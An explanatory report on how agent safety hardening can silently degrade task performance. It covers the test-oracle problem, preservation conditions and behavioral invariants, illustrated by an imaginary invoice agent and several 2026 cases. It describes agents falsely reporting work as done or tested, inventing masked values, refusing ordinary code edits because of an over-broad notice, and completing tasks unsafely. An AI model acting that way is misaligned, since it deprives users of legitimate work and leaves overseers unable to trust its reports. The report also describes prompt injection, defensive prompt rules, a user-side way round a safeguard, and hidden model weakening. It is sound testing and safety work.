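# Measuring whether safety interventions silently degrade AI agent task behavior

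## What hardening an agent means, and why there is no answer key

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, files or payments. Because an agent acts on outside systems, developers harden it against misuse and attack. Hardening is any change they make for that purpose, such as a stricter prompt, a filter, a permission limit, a switch to another model or further safety training. The original agent is the agent before the change, and the hardened agent is the agent after it.

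Hardening can also make an agent worse at benign tasks, meaning legitimate work that the change was not meant to affect. Some of this harm is easy to see because the agent refuses a request or stops with an error. Silent degradation is a loss of performance without an error, a refusal or any other notice to the user or operator. Detecting it requires checking whether the hardened agent's work is still correct, and most agent tasks have no answer key.

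### What happens in a run

In an imaginary company, the accounts team uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, then looks up the vendor and the purchase order cited in the invoice, which is the company's own record of what it agreed to buy. The agent then schedules a payment against that order and sends the accounts team a short report. Each of these steps is a tool call. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a vendor's name or an amount. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then decides what to do next.

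The trace is the record of those steps: tool calls, arguments, results and messages. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls it a trajectory and includes the model's reasoning in it. The end state is the condition of the outside systems when the run is over. For the invoice agent, that means which payments are scheduled, for how much, and against which orders. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of the end state. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent finishes with "Your flight has been booked", but the end state is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

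### Kinds of hardening

Much hardening is a response to prompt injection, an attack in which a third party plants instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an attacker might use a line in an invoice to tell the agent to forward the vendor list to an outside address. Developers can intervene at several points.

| Kind of hardening | How it acts on a run |
|---|---|
| Prompt rules | Add standing instructions that the model reads along with the task, such as a rule to ignore commands found in email |
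| Input and output filters | Remove, mask or block text on its way into or out of the model |
| Permission limits | Take away tools, or restrict the data and arguments a tool accepts, whatever the model asks for |
| Model routing | Sends some requests to a different model, often a less capable one |
| Safety training | Changes the model itself, and so can shift its behavior at any step of any task |

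Developers usually combine these methods. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists model training, monitoring that scans for attacks and blocks them, sandboxing, link checks, and confirmations before consequential actions. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the browser agent in Atlas with a new model that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacks) and strengthened the safeguards around it. Anthropic also uses routing. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a narrow set of higher-risk requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are either blocked or sent to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported that similar switching in the earlier Fable 5 was at first invisible to users.

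Some of this work is mechanical enough to automate. In *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that scans an agent application's source code for paths that could leak private data. It then rewrites prompts, sanitizes text passed between components, tightens the format of tool arguments, restricts tools to allowlists (lists of what is permitted) and cuts privileges to what the task needs. They tested it on five real codebases and on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The patched applications leaked nothing under basic attacks, and leaks fell by 91% under more forceful manipulation.

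The researchers were concerned throughout about disrupting legitimate work. They reviewed earlier defenses and found none that prevented leakage without some loss of usability, performance or scalability. Because tightening everything could damage legitimate functions, they patch only the places where sensitive data crosses a boundary. They then run benign variants of each task to confirm that the application still works. This is the difficult part, because a benign task can run to completion and still produce the wrong result.

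### The invoice agent after hardening

The imaginary company hardens its agent in three ways. It adds a prompt rule that the agent must treat email text as data, never as instructions. It restricts the agent's permissions so that it can send messages only to approved addresses. It also adds a filter that masks long digit strings in the email the model reads, to protect account numbers. The mask looks harmless because the payment tool takes bank details directly from the vendor's record, so the model never needs to see them.

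But some of the company's purchase-order numbers are also long digit strings. When an invoice cites one of these, the hardened agent gets a row of asterisks instead. It then searches the vendor's open orders and picks one whose amount roughly matches the invoice. Often there is only one candidate and the guess is correct. When a vendor has several open orders of similar size, the agent sometimes picks the wrong one. The payment tool accepts the wrong order because it exists and is open. The vendor still gets the right amount in the right account, and the agent reports the invoice as done.

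The only error is in one field of the payment record. It may go unnoticed until weeks later, when a manager sees that one order is over budget and another still shows no payment for goods that arrived long ago. By then, few people would suspect that a filter on incoming email was the cause.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of checking whether an output is correct. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject. Howden later described the oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness", in a text that DevelopSense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015) reprints in part. His examples included tables, hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of the requirements. An accountant who knows which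 order each delivery belongs to would also be an oracle.

Howden held that testing requires such a mechanism to exist. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) dealt with programs that lack one, including those "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". She and a colleague, Davis, had proposed the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a separate team writes independently, so that a disagreement between the two versions exposes a fault. Weyuker also observed, in a line that DevelopSense quotes, that testers can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a cosine of 4.2 must be wrong because cosines lie between −1 and 1.

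The oracle problem arises when there is no way to check whether an output is right, or when checking takes too much work. For agents, the amount of work is often the obstacle. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that for many systems, the only way to know whether the outputs are right is to redo the work, by hand or by expensive judgment. To produce an answer key for next month's invoices, a clerk would have to process them, which is the work the company bought the agent to avoid.

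Barr and colleagues give the idea a formal shape that helps in judging any particular check. An oracle D is a function that takes a record a of what the tester did and observed, and returns true or false. The function is partial: on some records it returns no verdict at all. Behind it stands the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right and that nobody can know except in trivial cases. Two properties then describe how far D can be trusted:

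- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

Suppose the company's check passes any run that ends with a payment of the invoiced amount to the right vendor. That check is unsound, because it also passes payments made against the wrong order. A check that requires the same sequence of tool calls as last month is incomplete, because it fails runs that reach the right payment by another route. Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. A tester therefore has to know whether each check passes bad runs or fails good ones.

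The survey also explains why ordinary software monitoring offers so little protection against silent degradation. Some oracles need no knowledge of the task because they detect events that are faults in nearly any program, such as crashes and unhandled exceptions. Barr and colleagues call these implicit oracles, and silent degradation by definition gets past them. At the other extreme, testers build oracles from a formal specification. These make up the largest group in the survey, with 317 of the 694 publications it counted from 1978 to 2012, but few companies have a formal specification of how to handle an invoice.

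Language models have since added another option. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, describes models that write the oracle for a program and models that act as the oracle themselves. Using a model to judge traces costs far less than using a clerk, but the model can judge only from the information it is given. If it sees the same masked email as the invoice agent, it cannot determine which order the vendor cited and may well rate the agent's choice as reasonable.

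### Why agents have the problem badly

Several features of agents make an oracle harder to obtain. The first is that a task can have many acceptable outcomes. Huo and colleagues describe correctness in an agent as "distributional rather than point-valued". The same request can lead to different and equally good responses, and what counts as good can depend on who is asking. The invoice agent may report in two lines or six, and may look up the order before or after the vendor. Anthropic describes a case in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The model had found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test's designers had in mind.

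People may also disagree about the right answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) makes this point about language-model software in general and adds a practical reason why answer keys are scarce. Teams that trained their own models had to collect labeled examples first and could keep some for testing, but teams that start from a ready-made model skip that step and usually have no labeled data.

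Longer tasks make this problem worse. Huo and colleagues report that a coding agent often takes more than 40 steps to resolve one issue in a software project, and a misreading near the start can spread through everything that follows. A conventional program tends to throw an exception where it fails, but an agent may carry on, and the consequences of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later. In the invoice case, the mask acts when the agent reads the email and the damage appears in the payment schedule only a few calls later, yet even then each step looks sensible by itself.

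The environment also changes between runs. Orders close, vendors change banks, and the agent's own actions alter the records the next run will use. If a tester submits the same invoice twice, the agent should notice the second time that the company has already paid. Testers therefore have to restore the outside systems to a known condition before each run, and this step can fail too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a related problem in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. τ-bench's scoring function compares the agent's final database with the one a reference solution would have produced. To do this, it resets the database, applies the reference solution and never restores the agent's version. Software that scores the run again after the session has ended therefore reads the reference solution's database instead of the agent's.

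Other users of the benchmark had already reported the flaw, and Chen measured how it affected scores. In 4,320 runs that Chen's own software had scored after the session, the success rate was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls against a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's success rate by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. The benchmark's own runner avoids this error because it captures the agent's result before the reset. But a company that compared its original and hardened agents with a scorer like Chen's could have missed a large drop in task success, because wrong end states would have passed for both agents.

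The same agent can also, by chance, make different tool calls on the same input and reach a different result. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate on a task will succeed in all of three runs only about 42% of the time. One failure after hardening may therefore have nothing to do with the hardening, and one success is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### Checking without the right answers

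A program can fail a test even when nobody knows the correct output. Suppose a program computes sines, and no one knows the correct value of sin(1.234). Because sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, a tester can run the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the program may still be faulty, since one that always returned zero would pass, but the test would have caught many faults.

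The accounts department likewise has no list of correct payments for future invoices, but it knows a good deal about what correct payments look like and can compare against the original agent. Barr and colleagues distinguish repairs, which should keep the old oracle, from changed requirements, which replace it on some inputs and keep it on the rest. Hardening is a changed requirement, because the company wants different behavior when an email contains an attack but wants the old standard to hold on benign tasks. The original agent's record on those tasks is a natural place to start, though that agent also made mistakes.

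Testers have four main ways to use such knowledge:

- A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks with checks, such as fifty past invoices whose correct orders a clerk has confirmed, which the tester reruns after every change.
- Differential testing runs the original and the hardened agent on the same inputs and examines where they disagree.
- A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the results of two or more related runs must relate, whatever the correct answer is, as with the two sines.
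- A behavioral invariant is a condition that every acceptable run must satisfy and that a tester can check on that run alone, for example that the order on the payment matches the order on the original, unmasked invoice.

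## How a safety change can break a task without raising an error

The check that will catch a loss depends on the form the loss takes. The wrong order number in the invoice example is one of several forms. The table gives an example of each for the same imaginary agent and lists the person most likely to notice it.

| Form of loss | Example in the invoice agent | Who would notice, and when |
|---|---|---|
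| Open refusal | Declines an invoice because the goods on it look dangerous | The accounts team, on reading the agent's reply |
| Early stop | Reads the invoice, looks up the vendor and ends the run without scheduling a payment | The vendor, when the payment is overdue, unless someone counts invoices against payments |
| Dropped step | Schedules the payment without comparing the invoice with the purchase order | Nobody, until a vendor overcharges and the company pays |
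| Wrong or emptied argument | Books the payment to the wrong order, or leaves the reference field blank | A manager reviewing budgets, or a vendor who cannot match the payment, weeks later |
| Invented content | Reports a delivery date that a filter had removed from the email | Anyone who relies on the date and then goes back to the original email |
| False report of completion | Reports that it queried a price with the vendor, although a permission limit blocked the message | The accounts team, when it asks why the vendor never answered |
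| Weaker model | Takes the same steps but misreads complicated invoices more often | An engineer who checks the model's name in the logs, or a clerk who sees corrections pile up over months |
| Extra cost or delay | Pays correctly after twice as many calls | The accounts team, when the bill arrives or an early-payment discount lapses |

An open refusal is the easiest of these to see, but even a refusal can go unnoticed when an agent delegates work. Many agents hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that does that part and returns a result. If the subagent refuses, only the agent that started it receives the refusal. That agent may then do the part badly itself or leave it out of its report.

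Permission limits tend to cause early stops and dropped steps. OpenAI originally ran the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, with no network access, partly to reduce prompt injection. But the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for that model, says a coding task may need a software package that the user forgot to install. Users wanted more flexibility, and OpenAI now lets them choose for each project which sites the agent may reach. An agent that cannot fetch a package may stop and explain why. Or it may skip the tests that need the package and deliver code that has not been run.

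Safety training can make a model leave out part of an answer without refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to "safe-complete" high-risk cybersecurity requests, which means giving the most helpful answer it can without the risky part. If the model mistakes a benign request for a high-risk one, the user gets an incomplete answer that may look complete. In test scores, refusals and safe-completions can also look like a lack of knowledge. GPT-5.2-thinking seemed to do worse than related models on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge, but OpenAI attributes the lower score to the model refusing or safe-completing in 30% of cases, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-codex.

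Filters cause a different problem, because the model may make up the missing information, as the invoice agent did when it guessed at masked order numbers. In comparisons of FIDES, a defense that limits what untrusted data can influence, agents also invented outputs to fill such gaps. An invented value in a tool argument leaves a record that someone can later compare with the source, but if the value appears only in the agent's report, the reader may be unable to check it without opening the original email.

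Agents also falsely report completing tasks without any hardening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes examples among the model's shortcomings. In one, the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it reported that a software release was healthy without checking enough. Hardening can create more occasions for such reports because the agent might describe any blocked tool call as done.

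### A malware notice on ordinary files

In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that a safety notice was preventing work on harmless code. The complaint is issue 49363 on GitHub, the site where Anthropic collects reports about the tool. *Regression*, a Hacker News thread about the issue, opens with an account from a user who had the same trouble in Claude Managed Agents, a related service in which Anthropic hosts the agent. This user wanted the agent to write code in an employer's repository. The sessions went as follows:

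1. The agent opened a file, and the software around the model attached a notice to the contents. The notice instructed the model to check the file for malware.
2. The model analyzed the file, which took time and tokens (the units of text by which Anthropic bills), and concluded that the file was harmless.
3. The notice also restricted changes to the code. Its writers meant this for malware, but the wording did not contain that condition.
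4. The model took the restriction to cover any code at all, declined to write anything and quit.
5. Anthropic charged for the session.

The user's task stopped before it was finished, and the user paid extra for the malware analysis. "Regression" in the title means that an old fault had come back. The same user says Anthropic had dealt with the problem once before, and only after an earlier Hacker News discussion. All of this comes from users describing their own sessions. The account is good evidence of how the failure happens, but the user who opened the thread did not count how many sessions failed, so it is poor evidence of the failure rate.

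The failure appeared when the agent read a harmless file and then had to change it, which is what coding agents do most often. A test on malicious files would have missed it because the notice would have worked as intended there. A test of whether the agent could still read and explain ordinary code would also have missed it.

Another user in the thread got around the notice by telling the model that the code was not malware, after which the model stopped scanning those files. This works when a person is in the conversation, but a subagent usually runs with nobody there to correct it. Another commenter suggested changing the software to run the malware check and, if the file passes, rewind the conversation to the point before the check. The agent would then continue without the notice or the analysis in its context, and malicious files would still trigger a refusal.

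### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Claude Code refused ordinary edits, which Anthropic had not intended. Two months later, the company deliberately reduced a model's performance without telling users when it was happening.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but has additional safeguards. Classifiers, which are smaller automated checks, look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

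Anthropic treated a further category differently. It wanted to avoid speeding up other companies' work on frontier language models, such as building systems for pretraining or designing AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage of the system card in full. Anthropic wrote there that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Instead, the company would limit the model's effectiveness by methods such as these:

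- Prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives.
- Steering vectors, which add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small set of weights and leaves the rest alone.

In the old version, the same model answered with its abilities reduced. The original system card rules out a switch to a less capable model, and the revised card's section on model welfare still describes the old version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), however, wrote in the Fortune article *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the program would default to a less capable model. The difference matters to testers because a switch to another model can show up in a log as a different name, while a steered model keeps its name.

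Such an intervention can also have unintended effects. According to Anthropic, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with signs of apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the unmodified model, but a model could do worse work without showing distress.

Anthropic argued that hiding the safeguard let it target requests more narrowly, with few false positives (legitimate requests wrongly caught). It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. These figures imply a heavy effect on those organizations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and each sent an average amount, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they sent more than average. An outsider sending random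 requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard even once, and would not know which request had triggered it.

The essayist also suggests a security reason for hiding the intervention. Many automated attacks on safeguards send a model thousands of variations and use each visible refusal to decide what to change next. Hiding the intervention removes that feedback. But the essayist wonders why, if this works so well, Anthropic did not also hide its cybersecurity safeguards.

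Criticism came within a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the statement "appalling". Some objections concerned who gets to do AI research. The objection most relevant to testing was that users cannot report a false positive they cannot see. Users had often complained when earlier safeguards blocked harmless requests, and the essayist credits those complaints with making the classifiers more accurate. With a hidden safeguard, Anthropic would lose that information, and the safeguard's scope could grow while users noticed at most a vague decline. The essayist's friends in safety research could not tell whether their projects would trigger it and hesitated to use the model at all.

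Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether outsiders could detect the change. One expected a well-resourced adversary to learn to recognize the model's weakened answers after studying it for a few hours. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's full-strength work on a problem has nothing to compare the weakened version with. The second commenter's argument is stronger for most users, who could not get Mythos 5 and so had no original agent to run for comparison.

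Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement to WIRED, which included an apology and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic would now visibly route flagged requests about frontier model development to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories. One commenter on the essay, linking to a post from Anthropic's developer account, wrote that the visible version produced a much higher rate of false positives, which the company hoped to reduce. Another commenter reported already being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This user said that the work was good and that they would not have noticed the change without the notice.

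### What a fallback looks like now

Anthropic says that in its apps, when a request to the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 triggers a fallback to a less capable model, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that wrote the response. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so material the user never typed can trigger the fallback. The less capable model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. For example, if someone processed a batch of invoices in one conversation, a toxicology supplier's product list might trigger the biology check, and the less capable model would handle the remaining invoices.

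For developers who call the model from their own software, Anthropic instead blocks the request and returns "a 200 response with a stop reason" until they configure a fallback. On the web, 200 is the standard code for success, so a monitoring system that only counts error codes would record a normal call. The developer's software has to read the stop reason to detect that the model declined. If it doesn't, the task ends early and the refusal goes unnoticed.

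A visible fallback can lower an agent's score, as it did in Anthropic's own tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line coding tasks. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 five times on each task, and it scored 88.0%. Fable 5, which has the same weights plus safeguards, scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

If the safeguards affected only the trials in which they triggered, about a fifth of the total, then the average gap of 3.7 percentage points means that success in those trials fell by roughly 18 points. That is more than the weaker model alone would explain, since Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the full benchmark, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. The safeguards may have caught tasks on which Opus is especially weak, or taking over halfway through may make a task harder. With this many trials, some of the gap could also be chance.

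A tester could also miss the loss by choosing a benchmark that barely shows it. The two versions scored 80.3% and 80% on SWE-bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software projects, and both scored 85.0% on a test of operating a computer through its screen.

### Rerouting in Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and began routing some Codex traffic to a less capable model. OpenAI built a two-stage monitor for the release. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether that material is harmful or high-risk. OpenAI uses these decisions to reroute traffic, among other things.

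OpenAI reports that the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts and 88.8% of the risky responses in a set of examples labeled by security experts. Of the items it flagged, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the responses were actually risky. OpenAI deliberately made the set hard by including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed, so these are not the rates that ordinary users face. The company says it chose to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, and that the system will sometimes block low-risk work.

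A week after the release, a Codex subscriber noticed that the agent had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging, saw GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered, and asked in *Ask HN* (2026) whether OpenAI was silently rerouting people. Vaughan's guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, which draws on OpenAI's documentation, describes two signs of rerouting, a notice in the product and the model name in the logs. It also cites a user whom the system flagged in April during routine work on a program's interface. Unlike the Codex subscriber, the Fable 5 user checking mathematics could not feel a difference, which suggests that impressions are an unreliable way to detect a weaker model.

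For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI now runs an additional check on some requests, tells the user that this may take longer, and may offer a retry with a faster but less capable model. The switch is optional, and OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". The loss is then a delay, which can also affect unrelated work. After many risky-looking requests from an account, OpenAI may run the check on every request from it for a while.

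In OpenAI's interface for developers, a flagged request can produce an error with the code cyber_policy, according to the company's *Cybersecurity checks*. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the error may arrive partway through a response. By then, earlier tool calls in the run have already taken effect, so an invoice agent could schedule a payment and never send its report. If an organization does not identify its individual users, OpenAI may also suspend access for the whole organization, so one team's security testing could stop another team's invoice agent. These safeguards differ from those in Codex, so testing an agent in one product does not show how it will behave in the other.

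### Intended and unintended losses

The refusals in Claude Code were accidental, as were the changes behind a decline in quality that Anthropic described in a postmortem the same month. But Anthropic meant Fable 5 to do worse on frontier model development. This difference matters a great deal when judging the company's conduct. It also determines the remedy, because an engineer can fix a badly worded notice by adding the missing condition, while removing a deliberate limit requires a policy change.

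A single safeguard can cause both intended and unintended losses. The hidden safeguard did what Anthropic wanted when it weakened an answer about building a rival to Claude. If it weakened an answer to a safety researcher whose project only resembled such work, that was a false positive, and the researcher would have received similarly plausible but poorer help.

In each case, an outside tester has only the task, the agent's output and perhaps a trace from which to judge whether the work is worse than it would have been without the safety change. If the company publishes a list of restricted subjects, the tester can use it to guess which benign tasks lie close to the boundary, but not to tell how much worse the agent does on them. The developer is better placed because it can run the same weights with and without the safeguard, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A company that hardens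 its own agent can make a similar comparison if it keeps a working copy of the original.

Disclosure, such as a notice or a model name in a log, helps testers decide which runs to examine first. If there is neither, they can narrow the search to causes such as prompts and filters. But an accounts team that learns Opus 4.8 handled Tuesday's invoices still has to check whether it applied the payments to the right orders.

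## Writing down what must not change: preservation conditions and behavioral invariants

To check Tuesday's payments, the accounts team needs a written standard. It can't simply require the hardened agent to behave as the original did, because the company hardened the agent to change its behavior. If an invoice contains an instruction to forward the vendor list, the original agent might obey, but the hardened agent must not. Requiring identical behavior would also rule out harmless differences in wording or step order, and even the original agent would fail, since its own runs vary.

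A better standard identifies the inputs on which the agent must do as well as before and defines what doing well means. The company should write it before anyone sees test results. Otherwise the company can easily write a standard that just describes what the hardened agent already does.

### Dividing the inputs

The inputs fall into three groups.

| Group | Example | What the hardened agent should do |
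|---|---|---|
| Preserve | An ordinary invoice that cites an open order | Pay it against that order, as before |
| Change | An invoice with a planted line asking for the vendor list | Ignore the planted line and process the rest of the invoice as usual |
| Disputed border | An email in which the vendor asks the company to apply the invoice to a different order from the one printed on it | Not yet decided |

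Even in the "change" group, only part of the behavior should change. The planted line is an attack, but the invoice around it may be genuine, and the vendor still expects payment.

The borderline case is difficult because the company's new prompt rule forbids following instructions in email. A vendor's correction of its own mistake is useful information, but an attacker could write the same sentence. Queuing the email for a clerk may be best. The company has to write down whatever it decides, or two testers will label similar emails in opposite ways.

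*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) describes two nearly identical questions in CRMArenaPro, a public benchmark for agents that work in sales software. Both ask whether recent discussions qualify a sales lead. An agent is scored as correct if it refuses one as a privacy violation and answers the other. No consistent rule fits both labels, so an agent that treats the two questions alike will lose a point on one of them.

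Testers will rarely find a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable agent behavior in existing benchmarks. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 61% gave the agent no security or safety requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals that left words such as "unsafe" or "private" undefined.

Someone at the company therefore has to decide which behavior must be preserved. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) has the business owner approve the intended behavior, with help from experts in the work. An engineering lead helps write the evidence requirements and maintains the tests. At the imaginary company, the head of accounts would decide, and the security team would advise on which attacks are realistic. The engineers who built the filter should not decide alone, because whenever the filter broke an invoice, they could remove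 that invoice from the "preserve" group. Song similarly bars automated optimizers from changing the criteria used to score them.

Song also suggests finding the border by having at least two experts independently label a sample of cases. Persistent disagreement usually means that a rule is ambiguous. The method comes from practice, and Song reports no controlled trial of it, but two clerks could try it on a hundred old emails in an afternoon.

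### Results instead of wording or order

For inputs in the "preserve" group, the company can now state a preservation condition: the hardened agent must reach an acceptable result about as often as the original agent does. A result has two parts, the end state and what the agent tells the user. For one kind of input x, let A(x) be the set of acceptable results. With s for the end state, m for the message, and O and H for the original and hardened agents, the condition is:

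Pr[(s_H, m_H) ∈ A(x)] ≥ Pr[(s_O, m_O) ∈ A(x)] − Δ

Here Δ is the largest loss the company will accept, chosen before testing. The company should apply the condition separately to each important kind of invoice, because an average over all invoices could hide a large loss among vendors with several open orders of similar size, the ones the masking filter affects.

The set A(x) can contain many results. In Song's example, a program divides a demand of 1,300 kilowatts between two data centers, one with 1,000 kilowatts available and the other with 500. Many divisions are correct, so the test checks that the parts add up to 1,300 and that neither center exceeds its limit, instead of comparing the answer with one stored division. Similarly, Song counts a different order of tool calls as a failure only when the order matters, as when an agent must verify a caller's identity before opening a record.

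The preservation condition should include the agent's message because the message can mislead people even when the end state is correct. If the agent queues an invoice for a clerk but reports it as paid, nobody will look in the queue. The software that displays the result can also mislead people. In an example from Song, the system reports insufficient evidence, but the screen shows a green "Confirmed" card.

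It also helps to write the condition in the accounts department's terms, without tool names, because hardening often replaces or restricts tools. An agent that sends the same message through a new, restricted email tool would fail a condition that requires a call to the old one. Song keeps tool names out of the written specification and puts them in the checks that refer to it.

### Successes that the company should want to lose

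The preservation condition compares the hardened agent with the original, but some of the original's apparent successes may have been unsafe. Suppose a vendor emails to say that the finance director has approved an invoice by phone and that it needs no purchase order. The original agent pays it, and because the claim happens to be true, the payment looks like a success. The hardened agent puts the invoice in the clerk's queue instead. A simple comparison would count this as a lost task, although the company never wanted an email to be enough to release money.

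In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) measured how often an agent can reach its goal in an unsafe way. They started with 40 tasks that their agent could already complete from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. They kept the users' instructions but changed the files, settings or other conditions on the computer to produce 45 new tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that now also contains history from other sites, which a careless agent would delete too. Each task still has a safe solution. Software checks whether the agent reached the goal and whether the files, permissions and other things it should have left alone are intact.

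The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the goal in all 45 runs but broke a safety condition in 37.8% of them. These rates do not describe ordinary office work, because the researchers deliberately made the unsafe route plausible and often easier than the safe one.

They then added a guardrail, a second model that reviewed each action before it ran. The guardrail could reject an action and explain why, and the agent could try again twice before the run stopped. The share of safe successes remained exactly 62.2%. The published percentages and the changes that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan describe imply these counts:

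| Without the guardrail | Safe success with it | Unsafe completion with it | Stopped by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 safe successes | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| 17 unsafe completions | 1 | 15 | 1 |

A tester who counted only whether the agent reached the goal would see two fewer completions with the guardrail, but one of those two was unsafe and ought to disappear. A tester who compared only the totals for safe success would see no loss, because one newly safe run offset a safe success that the guardrail stopped. Finding that loss requires comparing the runs task by task. There are so few changes that chance could explain all of them, but the table shows that a tester should count how many of the original agent's safe successes are still safe successes with the guardrail.

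Testing the guardrail by itself would not have revealed the problem. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also gave it single actions to judge. It correctly allowed all 49 actions from ordinary OSWorld runs, but correctly judged only half of those from the modified tasks.

Unsafe original agents may be common in business settings too. Hong and colleagues tested agents on three benchmarks covering customer service, a car's voice assistant and medical records. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, 20% to 78% of tasks included violations that ordinary code could have prevented. The preservation condition can account for unsafe originals if A(x) is defined without reference to what the original agent did. If A(x) excludes payments without an approved order, the original agent fails on the phone-approval email and the hardened agent passes.

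### Six invariants for the invoice agent

Listing A(x) in full for every invoice would bring back the oracle problem. Behavioral invariants avoid much of that work, because a tester can check them on a single run without knowing the correct payment. A run that breaks a correctly written invariant is wrong, but a run that satisfies it may still be wrong, so in Barr and colleagues' terms the invariant is complete but usually not sound.

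The company could begin with these six:

| Invariant | Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Every payment reported as made has a matching tool call | For each payment in the report, find a successful payment call with the same vendor and amount |
| Approved order | No payment lacks an approved order | Look up the order number from each payment call in the order system |
| Cited order | If the invoice cites a valid order, the payment goes against that order | Compare the order number in the payment call with the one in the original, unfiltered email |
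| Vendor and amount | Payments for an invoice go to its vendor and do not exceed its total | Compare the invoice with all payment records for it, including earlier ones |
| Approved recipients | Messages go only to approved addresses | Compare the address in each message call with the approved list |
| Resolved invoice | Every invoice ends as paid, queued for a clerk or openly declined | Look for each invoice in the payment schedule, the clerk's queue and the agent's report |

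Only the cited-order invariant catches the error the masking filter causes. When the agent guesses wrong, it still makes a real payment to the right vendor against an approved order, so the run passes the other five checks. The cited-order check has to read the email as the vendor sent it, so the trace needs an identifier the checker can use to fetch the original.

Even this check misses the runs in which the agent guesses correctly. Song would reject those runs too, because under Song's rules a failed or empty lookup is missing evidence, and the agent must stop or pass the decision to a person instead of filling in a value. Song gives the example of another power-allocation program, whose users need 600 kilowatts. One data center has 400, and the record for the other is missing. A common programming shortcut turns the missing record into zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts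 that may not exist.

The company could add an invariant that the order number must appear in the invoice text the agent received. This would flag every guess, including correct ones, and reveal the filter's effect much sooner. But clerks sometimes look up a missing order number themselves, and the head of accounts may want the agent to do the same. Then a correct guess is acceptable, and the condition is not an invariant. The company can still count how often the condition fails, as a warning that the agent has less information than before.

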